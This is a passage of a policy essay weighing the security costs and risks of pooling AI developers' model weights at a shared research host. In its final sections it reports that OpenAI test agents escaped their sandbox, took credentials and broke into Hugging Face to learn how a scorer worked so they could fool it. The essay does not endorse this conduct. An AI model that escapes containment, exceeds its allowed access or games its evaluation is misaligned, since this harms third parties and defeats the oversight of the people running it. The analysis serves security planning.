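RAND's staffing figures give the clearest estimate of what sharing a facility would save. At SL3, RAND suggests a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5% of the organisation if that is more. At SL4, the team grows to about 100, and at least ten of them need hands-on experience with state-backed hackers. Five separate SL4 hosts would therefore need around 500 security staff, at least 50 of them with that experience. A shared host would need about 200, even if its team had to be twice the minimum size. A small research organisation would struggle to hire even one SL4 team.

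The two-person rule has a similar effect. If the secure area operates day and night, keeping two people there takes at least nine employees working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sick leave, so five sites would need at least 45.

| What the cost grows with | Examples | Savings from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Shielded building, guards, security team, screening of incoming data | Large |
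| Number of developers | Enclave hardware, chips to run each model, delivery of new weights | Small |
| Number of visitors | Background checks, escorts, monitoring, code review | Some, if the same researchers would otherwise visit several hosts |

A researcher comparing five companies' models could go through one background check instead of five. But every visitor still needs monitoring, and anyone outside the top tier needs an escort at all times in the secure area. Thiergart and colleagues also call for repeat checks every 13 to 18 months, depending on the tier. For a host with many visitors, these costs could grow faster than its budget.

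The chips for running the models will probably be a large expense too. A host could save money by running one company's model in the morning and another's in the afternoon on the same machines, but this would break RAND's SL3 rule against sharing machines between organisations. A hidden program left behind in the morning might be able to read the afternoon's weights. The saving would not be worth the risk, because sharing machines would create the kind of common failure that makes pooling dangerous.

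How much developers save by sharing a facility depends on whether each weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, which Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided in the draft SL5 standard. If separate racks are enough, five developers can share almost everything around them. If each enclave needs a separate building, the shared facility would have to be a campus, where developers could still share guards and a security team but would save much less on construction.

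### One data limit for each model

Sharing the outgoing connection would be a mistake as well. For SL4, RAND suggests limiting the total data that leaves the protected system each year to about 5% of the size of the weights, though it says the right figure needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, the limit would be about 50 gigabytes a year.

Suppose a shared host holds five such models and gives them one connection with a combined allowance of 250 gigabytes. A thief who gains control of it could use the whole allowance on one model and extract data equal to a quarter of its size in a year. That may be enough for a working copy. If the original stores each weight in 16 bits, a version compressed to four bits per weight is a quarter of the size, and RAND notes that four-bit versions perform decently.

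With a separate 50-gigabyte limit for each model, the same theft would take five years, by which time the model would be badly out of date. RAND also advises companies to allow for compression when setting these limits, so a real limit would be even tighter. Giving each developer its own enclave and hardware limit would keep pooling from weakening this defence.

The same limit severely restricts researchers. If 50 people share 50 gigabytes a year, each gets about 2.7 megabytes a day. In a model with 100 layers that produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per layer, the internal activity for a single token comes to two megabytes. A researcher could therefore take out a full record of about one token per day, but studies of a model's internals often need millions of tokens. Researchers have to do the analysis inside the enclave and take out only the results.

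### Why the rules get in researchers' way

The draft also bans interactive coding inside the enclave. Many researchers work this way, writing a few lines, looking at the result and using it to decide what to write next. Under the draft, staff must test all code and sign it cryptographically before it enters the enclave, and the chips run only signed code.

The ban is justified because someone who can run any code next to the weights can copy them, or hide pieces of them inside what look like ordinary results. Checking each operation separately isn't enough, because an attacker might combine several harmless ones to get data out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip's built-in software enforce an approved order of operations, which would leave researchers even less room to improvise.

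The SL5 draft standard doesn't specify how long testing and signing should take. If they took one working day per round of changes, an experiment that needed 30 rounds would take six weeks instead of an afternoon.

Screening would also complicate safety research. The draft requires all outside data, specifically including test data and prompts, to pass through an isolated area. Automated systems there look for attacks on the AI model, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to make it ignore its safety training). Safety researchers often want to test a model with jailbreaks, so the screening would flag the material they came to use. Human reviewers could let it through, but they would have to distinguish a researcher's attack from a real one.

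RAND is more accommodating. At SL3, it offers three ways to give researchers access:

- They can use a fixed set of functions that security staff have checked.
- They can run any code they like on a secure server that returns very little data.
- They can work freely in a sealed room from which no electronic device can leave.

Even at SL5, RAND expects research that needs direct access to the weights to take place on an isolated network. Up to 50 gigabytes of data may leave that network each month. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that some interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, may need this kind of access, though others dispute this.

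The sealed room would suit outside researchers much better than the draft's enclave. But a shared host has more reason than a developer to be strict, because its users change often and work for other organisations. RAND's experts estimated a 40% to 60% chance that a leading spy agency could get its own candidate into an average technology company in a way that helped it steal weights, and a chance above 80% for a top-priority state operation. Those figures assume only basic security, but a host that admits new researchers every month would give a spy agency many chances to try.

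Researchers could partly solve this by doing most of the work outside the weight enclaves, where the draft allows untested code and less dangerous models. They could develop and debug an experiment on a model that anyone can download, then submit only the finished version to the enclave. That would work well for running the same test on five companies' models, but badly for open-ended exploration, where each result determines what to try next.

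The vetting rules may also put researchers off. From the third tier upwards, people must accept limits on secondary employment and report foreign contacts. From the fourth, they must also give notice of travel. A company's own staff can manage these conditions, but a visiting professor already has another employer and probably colleagues in several countries, so a research host would have to write different rules.

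### Where the developers are now

In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, gave a personal estimate in *Security* that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3 (Thiergart, 2025). Thiergart thought that some of the most advanced might be starting on SL4 and that others were at a much lower level. Outsiders can't check the estimate because the companies don't publish this information, though the task force works with their security staff.

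In August 2024, Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the labs that took security most seriously. Under RAND's SL3, at most 50 people would have unrestricted direct access, and only on an isolated network.

The 2026 documents don't include grades for the companies, but they make it unlikely that any had reached SL5 by the spring. Thiergart and colleagues were still aiming for SL5 in 2028 or 2029, and they found that the AI chips then on sale lacked some of the protections it requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers might already be taking the basic measures and could probably begin on the third level immediately. However, their subject is protecting secret methods, which is harder than protecting weights. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is that most leading developers are around SL3, with a few higher and some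 lower.

### Why the top level may need a government

RAND expected that companies would probably need help from the national security community to put all the SL5 measures in place. Thiergart went further in 2025, saying that SL5, unlike the levels below it, will require industry and government to work together. The more cautious 2026 draft leaves open whether private vetting could ever be good enough. Companies can't search intelligence files for an applicant's name, though they can interview the applicant's references. Governments and their contractors can also buy stronger encryption devices than other companies can.

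This might favour pooling, because a government could provide clearances, equipment and warnings about attackers more easily to one host than to five. However, some readers of Hadshar and Davidson's essay thought a government could properly protect several sites.

But government help could shut out some of the researchers the host is meant to serve. Thiergart considers US clearances too slow for the AI industry and notes that a very large share of its technical staff are not US citizens. A very large share of outside researchers probably aren't either. A host that admitted only cleared Americans might be very secure, but it would be far less useful to a British government institute or a university laboratory with students from many countries.

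### The host has to match its strongest depositor

Suppose five developers are at SL3 and their shared host is at SL2. A criminal gang with ten skilled hackers and $1 million would probably fail against any of the developers, but it might well succeed against the host and steal all five models. Storing the models there would therefore undo much of the protection the developers had paid for. Five separate SL2 hosts would be just as easy to break into, but each break-in would yield only one model.

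If the host is at SL4 instead, most attackers who could defeat it could also defeat the developers, so the extra copies add some risk, but much less.

Pooling makes most sense for developers with similar security levels. If one developer is at SL4 and the other four are at SL2, a shared host needs SL4 security to avoid becoming the easiest place to steal the best-protected model. With separate hosts, each could match its own developer's level, so only one would need SL4. The shared host would also protect the other four models better than their developers do, but that would achieve little, since a thief could steal them from the developers instead.

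The required level will also rise. If leading developers reach SL5 in 2028 or 2029, a host that opens at SL3 in 2027 could become the easiest target within two years. Thiergart and colleagues warn that nobody can add the necessary buildings and hardware at short notice. The host would have to build to the security level its depositors expect to reach later, or agree in advance to delete a developer's weights once that developer's own security exceeds the host's.

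## Commercial clouds, Los Alamos and the 2023 Microsoft key theft

RAND's stricter security levels would keep weights away from outside companies. But the leading developers sell their models through cloud companies, some of which now hold the closed weights of direct competitors.

### Which clouds hold rivals' weights

A computer has to load a model's weights into memory to run it, so a cloud company that runs a closed model on its own machines must have a copy. But a cloud can also sell a model without holding it, by passing each question on to the developer's servers. Microsoft's AI marketplace, Foundry, offers Claude both ways. Either Azure, Microsoft's cloud, does all the processing, including the work on the AI chips, or Anthropic's own infrastructure does it (Tech Wire Asia, 2026).

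Amazon's Bedrock service is the clearest case of pooling. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that OpenAI revised its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft in spring 2026 so that other clouds could sell its models. Bedrock, which already sold Claude, later added OpenAI's models one after another, ending on 8 September with GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model (Amazon, 2026).

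Some of these models are unusually dangerous. Since August, approved customers have been able to use GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work. According to LiteLLM's developer guide *Amazon Bedrock Mantle*, Bedrock also offers Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking model that Anthropic restricted to trusted defenders. So at least one commercial cloud already holds the kind of weights that would most attract a thief to a research host.

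Google Cloud sells access to Claude, xAI's Grok and several Mistral models alongside Google's own Gemini, through a service formerly called Vertex AI. Google promises not to share customers' prompts with third parties, even for these partner models. It could hardly promise that if it forwarded the prompts to xAI or Anthropic, so it very likely runs the models itself.

| Cloud service | Closed models on sale include those of | Who runs them |
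|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon | Amazon |
| Microsoft Foundry | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Microsoft, except that Anthropic runs Claude |
| Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) | Google, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral | Google |

These clouds are only partly shared hosts, because each spreads its machines over many buildings. If a customer chooses Google's global option, Google may process the request in any region that supports the model, so several regions must have the weights. Similarly, InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) describes an Azure endpoint for Claude in Sweden whose processing may take place in the United States.

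A burglar in one building would therefore find only some of the copies, but the same company controls all the buildings, often with the same software and login system. For a remote attacker, that makes the cloud a single target with several developers' models in it.

### What separates one developer's weights from another's

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has published more about this than its competitors. Its *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that each developer's models go into a dedicated account, an isolated part of the cloud with its own permissions. Poolside, a smaller AI developer that uses Bedrock, says in its documentation that its models are encrypted in storage there.

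The developers can't get into these accounts. This protects customers, who don't want OpenAI or Anthropic reading their prompts, but it also means a developer can't check on its own weights. If somebody copied them, the developer would probably depend on Amazon to notice.

Separate accounts give little protection against a flaw in a system that has access to all of them. In an older AWS description, which a user quoted on the help forum AWS re:Post, each developer uploaded its models to an escrow account, and Bedrock's own account had permission to call them. Anyone who took over Bedrock's account might have been able to use every developer's models, though permission to run a model doesn't necessarily include permission to copy it.

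The newer system, Mantle, is meant to shut out Amazon's staff. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, employees cannot log in to the machines because Amazon leaves out the usual login tools. They manage the system through automated commands instead, and Mantle accepts only software with a valid signature. The parts that handle weights also use attestation, a signed proof from the hardware that it is running the approved software.

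Most of the promises in that description concern customers' prompts and the model's answers. Amazon's security chief, Amy Herzog, claims "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights" in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, but gives no details. The design should also protect weights, because an employee who can't log in to a machine can't easily copy a file from it. But somebody has to write and sign the software, and a malicious update with a valid signature would pass the check.

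Rival developers also share Mantle. It serves Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and AWS (2026) confirms that it serves OpenAI's GPT models to US government customers. A serious flaw in Mantle could put both companies' weights at risk, however carefully Amazon separates their accounts.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself, but Anthropic operates Claude on Azure's machines, as Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* confirms. A mistake by the Microsoft team that runs OpenAI's models is therefore less likely to expose Claude, though OpenAI and Anthropic both still depend on Azure. Microsoft's launch announcement describes where prompts go, who runs Claude and how customers pay, but not how Azure keeps Claude's weights separate from OpenAI's. Google's guide to partner models doesn't describe how Google separates different developers' weights either.

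Commercial pressure may weaken this division. InfoQ found that some European customers would rather have Microsoft run Claude, because they already trust Microsoft with their data, and that one large Dutch bank won't allow Claude through Foundry at all. To satisfy these customers, Anthropic would have to give Microsoft more control over its weights.

### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico is one of three US nuclear weapons laboratories. When it announced its partnership with OpenAI, it planned to move its Venado supercomputer to a classified network and share it with the other two, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. NNSA (2025), the government agency responsible for the three laboratories, announced that by 28 August 2025 Venado was on that network and running OpenAI's latest reasoning models. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model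 as o3.

Venado shows that a leading developer will let its closed weights run on a government computer. However, the arrangement pools users rather than developers. Researchers from three laboratories share one installation, which needs fewer copies of the weights than separate installations would. There seems to be no public announcement of another developer's closed weights on the machine, so a thief who broke in would presumably get only OpenAI's. If Venado still runs o3, those weights are worth little, because models that anyone can download have almost certainly surpassed o3.

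Military networks have moved further towards pooling. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, where it ran through the data company Palantir. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available only on unclassified ones. Los Alamos belongs to the Energy Department, so this doesn't conflict with o3 running on Venado. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reports that the Pentagon then made a deal to put Grok on its classified cloud.

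On 1 May the Pentagon announced a larger set of agreements for its classified networks. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counts seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, while DefenseScoop (2026) counts eight. The Pentagon left Anthropic out after a dispute over military uses of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the Defense Department was apparently using Claude Mythos Preview.

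If the companies carried out the agreements they signed, the Pentagon's classified networks probably now hold closed weights from several competitors. These networks are cut off from the public internet, so a model that runs on one needs its weights stored inside it. The networks cover many sites, and no public source shows whether two competitors' weights share a building, or even a cloud provider.

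### How one key opened mailboxes at 22 organisations

In 2023 hackers used a single stolen key to read mail at 22 organisations that relied on Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest account. The board was a US government panel of officials and private experts that investigated major computer break-ins. It interviewed 20 organisations for the review, including Microsoft's main competitors.

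When someone signs in to web mail, the provider's identity system issues a token, which works like a day pass. The system signs the token with a secret key, and the mail server lets in anyone whose token has a valid signature. A thief with the signing key can therefore forge a token for any user without knowing any passwords.

The hackers, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and investigators link to the Chinese state, had a signing key from 2016. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced the keys for its consumer accounts by hand, and stopped doing so that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic warning for keys that were too old, and the 2016 key still worked in May 2023.

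The stolen key should have opened only consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. Microsoft used different keys for businesses and governments, but customers had asked for a single service that listed the valid keys of both kinds. Microsoft provided it without properly updating the software that was supposed to tell the two kinds apart. The business mail system therefore accepted passes signed with the consumer key, and Storm-0558 could open "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

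The barrier between the two groups of customers failed partly because of a feature meant for their convenience. A research host would face similar pressure, because researchers comparing five companies' models would much prefer one login for all five. The simplest way to provide that is a single identity system that all five vaults trust.

Storm-0558 entered mailboxes at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

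The group could have taken far more. Microsoft believes it chose its targets selectively to lower the chance of detection, so its caution limited the number of victims, not any barrier between customers. A thief who wanted all the models at a research host would have less reason to hold back, particularly if the host was likely to discover the break-in and change its keys.

### Who noticed, and what the board blamed

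The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion on 15 June 2023, because the department's security staff had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The department told Microsoft the next day, and Microsoft took another ten days to work out that someone was forging tokens.

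The victims without the premium licence couldn't investigate properly even afterwards, because Microsoft had no past copies of the detailed logs to give them. A developer that stores its weights with a shared host could be in the same position if the host kept the access records to itself or deleted them after a month.

Sharing a provider helped with the response. One customer's alert led Microsoft to the other 21 organisations, and cancelling one key shut the hackers out of all 22. If they had run separate mail systems, each would have had to find and remove its own intruder. In a shared facility for model weights, one developer that noticed a break-in could protect the others in the same way. But a quick response would help less with models, because nobody can recall weights that have already been copied.

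The board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and blamed a series of avoidable errors and an inadequate security culture at Microsoft. It criticised Microsoft for the old key and the missing barrier, for failing to notice the theft of the key, and for misinforming customers about it. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the hackers had probably found the key in a file saved after a system crash. It soon realised it had no evidence that such a file contained the key, but didn't correct the announcement until March 2024. By the end of the review, Microsoft had considered 46 explanations and still didn't know how or when the hackers got the key.

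Microsoft's competitors already had protections against this kind of attack. Google relied as much as possible on tokens it recorded when it issued them, so a forged one wouldn't match any record. Amazon and Oracle gave each customer separate keys. The board recommended this because it limits how much one stolen key can open.

For a research host, this would mean using a different key for each developer's vault. Separate keys would help only if the host also stored them in different places, because a thief who broke into a single store would have them all.

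The board also advised clouds to use the same software library everywhere to check tokens. It found that Microsoft's use of several libraries had made correct checking harder and the repair more complicated. Five separate hosts with different software might likewise make more mistakes in total than one host with one carefully checked system. They would be less likely to make the same mistake at the same time, though, so different software still protects better against losing several developers' weights at once.

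### How far email is like weights

A forged token let Storm-0558 read all the mail in a mailbox, as its owner could. A Bedrock customer can only send questions to a model, so forging a customer's token wouldn't give a thief the weights. The thief would need to impersonate one of the internal services that load the weights, or find another way into the machines.

Weights are also much bigger than emails. At 100 kilobytes each, 60,000 emails would total six gigabytes, while the one-terabyte model in the earlier example is more than 160 times that size. If the host watches or limits outgoing data, a model would be much harder to remove than the emails.

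The key theft is therefore weak evidence about how often thieves will manage to steal weights, but much better evidence that customers' holdings can look separate and still depend on the same key.

The 2023 theft also suggests that capable thieves look for such keys. Investigators have linked Storm-0558 to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than 20 other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security firm RSA, whose login devices had tens of millions of users. In 2021, the group broke into Microsoft's corporate network and searched for information about its identity systems. An intelligence service with this approach would probably study a shared host's login system before attacking any single vault.

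### Whether large clouds still defend better

Most of these organisations would probably have been no safer with their own mail servers. The board heard that few organisations analysed the detailed access log closely, and that smaller ones would struggle to do it. Only a very large company can afford some of the strongest protections. For example, Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes how AWS used mathematical proof to check software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart.

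The board called cloud providers "one of our most important critical infrastructure industries" and concentrated on how they should improve, rather than telling customers to leave the cloud.

But unlike typical cloud customers, AI developers have large security teams of their own, so comparing them with a small think tank overstates how much security they would gain from the cloud. The reply is strongest as an argument against handing weights to individual universities, which are much more like the think tank.

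Microsoft's failure also shows the limits of the argument that pooled budgets improve security. In the earlier invented example, a host's risk fell steadily as its budget grew. Microsoft had far more money than any research host will have, yet it stopped changing old keys manually and didn't finish the automatic system that should have replaced the manual one. Its competitors avoided that weakness with similar resources, so serving many customers didn't make it inevitable. A larger budget makes good security possible, but the host's managers still have to choose it over new features and convenience.

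Depositors can't easily tell from outside whether they have. In June 2026 OpenAI's models on Bedrock received FedRAMP High approval, which the US government requires for its most sensitive unclassified work in the cloud. This approval is useful evidence, but the board found that government security rules didn't consistently require good practice, and it recommended changes to the FedRAMP programme. A developer would be wise to demand its own inspections and a copy of the access logs, whatever certificates the host has.

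### What one more host adds

Three cloud providers already hold Claude's weights, but one more copy could still raise the risk of theft. Suppose, again using invented figures, that Anthropic and the three providers each have a 2% chance per year of having the weights stolen, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 7.8%. Adding a research host with the same 2% risk raises it to 9.6%.

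That is an increase of 1.8 percentage points. If Anthropic had been the only holder, the same research host would have added just under two points. The existing copies make the extra risk smaller in proportion, but barely reduce it in absolute terms.

They matter more if a single thief picks the easiest target, because one of the four existing holders may well be less secure than a well-built research host.

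A research host could avoid part of the added risk by working inside a cloud that already has the weights. A thief who got through that cloud's central systems could have stolen the model even without the research copy, so the new risk would come mainly from the researchers' access. If that access adds 1% a year, the total chance of theft is 8.7%. The research copy then adds about half as much risk as it would in a separate facility.

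The same reasoning applies to joint loss, but only for models that the cloud already holds. Amazon and Microsoft have GPT and Claude, and Google has Claude and Gemini, but no one of these companies appears to sell all three models. A research host with all three would therefore create a new combination wherever it was, and at least one developer would have to trust a cloud company that it doesn't use now. Google might be reluctant to give Gemini's weights to Amazon, which competes with it in cloud computing and AI.

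The 1% for researchers' access is also the least certain number. Cloud customers send questions and get answers, and Mantle relies on nobody being able to log in to the machines. Researchers would need white-box access, and the clouds' experience with millions of ordinary customers is little evidence of how safely they could offer that. If the researchers' access added more than 2% a year, the cloud would lose its advantage over the separate facility in this example.

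## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and the Hugging Face break-in of 2026

Cloud customers can use a closed model but never receive a copy. In February 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced LLaMA, a language model in four sizes, and let approved researchers download the weights to their own machines. The largest version had 65 billion weights. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that LLaMA matched or beat much bigger models in tests, including OpenAI's GPT-3. The leak that followed is the best evidence about giving copies to individual researchers, which is one alternative to pooling weights in one facility.

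### From approved researchers to 4chan in a week

Universities, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply for access to LLaMA. Meta considered each application separately, and the licence allowed only noncommercial use. The model leaked a week after Meta began taking requests, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

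Meta appears to have responded with takedown requests, and at least one copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline. But users were also sharing the files directly between their computers, where no website could remove them. Meta said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who went looking for it.

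On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (US Senate, 2023). They argued that Meta should have expected the weights to spread, given how little it had done to protect them. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted them, and whether it had considered keeping the model on its own systems and letting researchers use it there.

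Nevo's calculation about a company's employees also applies to people who receive copies. If 1,000 people received the weights and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking them, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. So the leak doesn't show that researchers are unusually careless or dishonest.

It is also weaker evidence about a small distribution. If a developer supplied four research groups with five members each, the same 99.9% reliability would give only a 2% chance of a leak. That excludes the risk of somebody hacking the groups' computers, which is probably larger.

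Hurel and colleagues classify the LLaMA leak as accidental exposure, a category for failures without malicious intent. This seems only half right, because Meta didn't mean to publish the weights but whoever posted the link presumably did. Better procedures can prevent many accidents, but they are much less effective against someone who has a copy and wants to make it public.

The known harm was modest. Three months after the leak, the senators' examples of actual use were Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot built on LLaMA that gave wrong answers, and automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. They were more worried about what spammers and criminals might do later. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that open models had so far done much more good than harm. It added that Stanford was withholding Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta, so the leak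 was holding back careful researchers more than people willing to ignore the licence.

A leak of a model like Claude Mythos Preview could have been far worse than the LLaMA leak if it had happened before any free model had similar hacking abilities. The LLaMA leak was also easy to notice because somebody posted the link on a public forum.

The LLaMA leak is strong evidence against giving many people their own copies of a model's weights. It doesn't help much in choosing between one shared host and several separate ones, since neither would let visitors leave with a copy.

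### What OpenAI's agents reached at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in is more relevant to that choice. Many organisations keep models, datasets and small applications on Hugging Face's platform. Much of this material is public, but customers also store private data there.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. To measure the models' full ability, it ran the tests without some of the safeguards used in its public products. OpenAI intended the agents (copies of the models that carry out long tasks by themselves) to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's internal systems. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company didn't know it was happening.

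According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code storage and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

The agents took much less from customers than this access might suggest. According to Hugging Face's later findings, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym. They also read some technical records of search queries. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models, datasets or applications.

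These findings come from the two companies involved. The evaluator METR and the non-profit Redwood Research conducted an outside investigation, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security compromise from its scope. Their work is much more useful for understanding why the agents attacked.

### How the two companies noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It then closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, and finished the analysis in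 hours instead of the usual days.

OpenAI was slower to discover that its agents were involved. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether any OpenAI data was involved. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's network started the investigation that led to its agents. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its response, which helped the companies realise that they were investigating the same incident.

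OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had already seen an agent getting forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later estimated that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

A research host therefore shouldn't count on a developer to warn it about that developer's own agents. It would also need people available at all hours, and sharing a facility reduces that cost. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained most of their access over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

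### Breaking in to learn how a test was marked

Both companies first thought the agents were trying to steal answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) said in July that the agents had guessed Hugging Face might hold ExploitGym solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found a stranger motive. They examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. About 1,200 agents communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

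Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete properly. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had found them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents didn't need to fool it.

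This makes it harder for a host to predict who will attack it. Managers can rank their holdings by value and put the strongest defences around the weights, but an attacker may come for something the managers consider trivial, or for something the host doesn't have. Other intruders have gone after things besides models. The gang that attacked Fireworks reportedly wanted access tokens, and after an earlier break-in at Hugging Face, the company suspected that someone had reached secrets stored with customers' applications (Dataconomy, 2024).

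Pooling could bring more of these intruders to a single host. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of five developers' hosts attracts one attacker a year who wants something other than weights, and that each attempt has a 4% chance of success at a separate host and a 2% chance at a shared one. The five separate hosts would expose an average of 0.2 models a year. The shared host would face all five attackers, giving it a 9.6% yearly chance of a break-in that exposed all five models, or about 0.48 models a year on average. To match the separate hosts, it would have to lower the chance of success per attempt to about 0.8%.

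Exposed models aren't necessarily stolen. The agents at Hugging Face had access to far more than they took, and an intruder looking for test answers might ignore the weights. But some of the agents copied private data into a public dataset, where other people could have found it. An intruder with no interest in weights could expose the keys that protect them in the same way.

Anyone can download the public models on Hugging Face, so thieves have no reason to break in for them, and the break-in there doesn't show that thieves don't want models. A host for closed weights would attract people who wanted the weights as well as people who wanted something else.

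A shared facility would probably also hold test questions, scoring software and results, the kind of material that drew OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. Keeping these on a separate system would remove one reason to break into the system that holds the weights.

### What AI agents change about the attackers

Axios pointed out in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) that earlier attackers had used AI for separate jobs, such as writing code or phishing emails. At Hugging Face, agents carried out the whole intrusion. They found several flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, an ability that RAND's scale would normally associate with well-funded attackers.

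RAND classifies attackers partly by staff and budget, and cheap AI labour could make those classes less distinct. If agents could do a year of one person's hacking for $10,000, an OC3 gang with $1 million could buy as much labour as the 100 people in a spy agency's OC4 operation provide in a year. The gang still wouldn't have the agency's informants or its ability to intercept communications. But a host built to SL3, the level meant to stop such gangs, might no longer be safe from their network attacks.

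The July agents were imperfect attackers. They left a large trail for defenders to find, with about 17,600 recovered actions covered in Schneier's extract from the Hugging Face timeline. They also interfered with one another's work, and some refused to take part. OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to build better groups of agents deliberately, and calls this a credible threat in the near term. This is plausible because anyone can download GLM-5.3, which has strong hacking abilities.

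Agents could also weaken one advantage of separate hosts. With the same chances as before, a thief who can run only one operation would steal an average of 0.04 models by attacking one of five separate hosts and 0.1 by attacking the shared host. A thief with enough agents could attack all five separate hosts at once and steal an average of 0.2 models, twice as many as from one attempt on the shared host.

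But the thief could instead use those agents for five attempts on the shared host. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the average number of models stolen would rise to 0.48, and separate hosts would be safer again. Repeated attempts on the same defences probably aren't that independent, because a flaw absent on the first attempt will also be absent on the second. Still, a newer model may find flaws that an older one missed. Cheap agents therefore don't make either arrangement clearly safer than the other, though they make a host's weakest software more dangerous.

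### The models already inside

A research host would also have to worry about the models it was studying. Hurel and colleagues distinguish deliberate attacks, accidents and misbehaviour by the model itself, but concentrate on the first two. The Hugging Face break-in was the third kind. The agents that carried it out came from a test environment, and by 19 July agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

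Safety researchers often want to test models with their safeguards turned off, as OpenAI did. If a model escaped its test environment at a shared host, it could end up on the same network as four competitors' weights, whereas a separate host would hold only its own developer's weights. This is one of the better arguments against pooling, and it applies even if every visitor is honest and no outsider attacks.

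The host could reduce the danger by banning tests in which models act as agents. Researchers can study a model's activations while it answers fixed questions without giving it a computer to use. Developers could run the riskier tests on their own premises, but researchers then couldn't do one of the things they might most want to do at the host.

Safeguards can help where the research allows them. OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym tests. This result comes from OpenAI's own experiments after the incident, and the safeguards don't help researchers who need to see how the model behaves without them.

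### How much isolation would help

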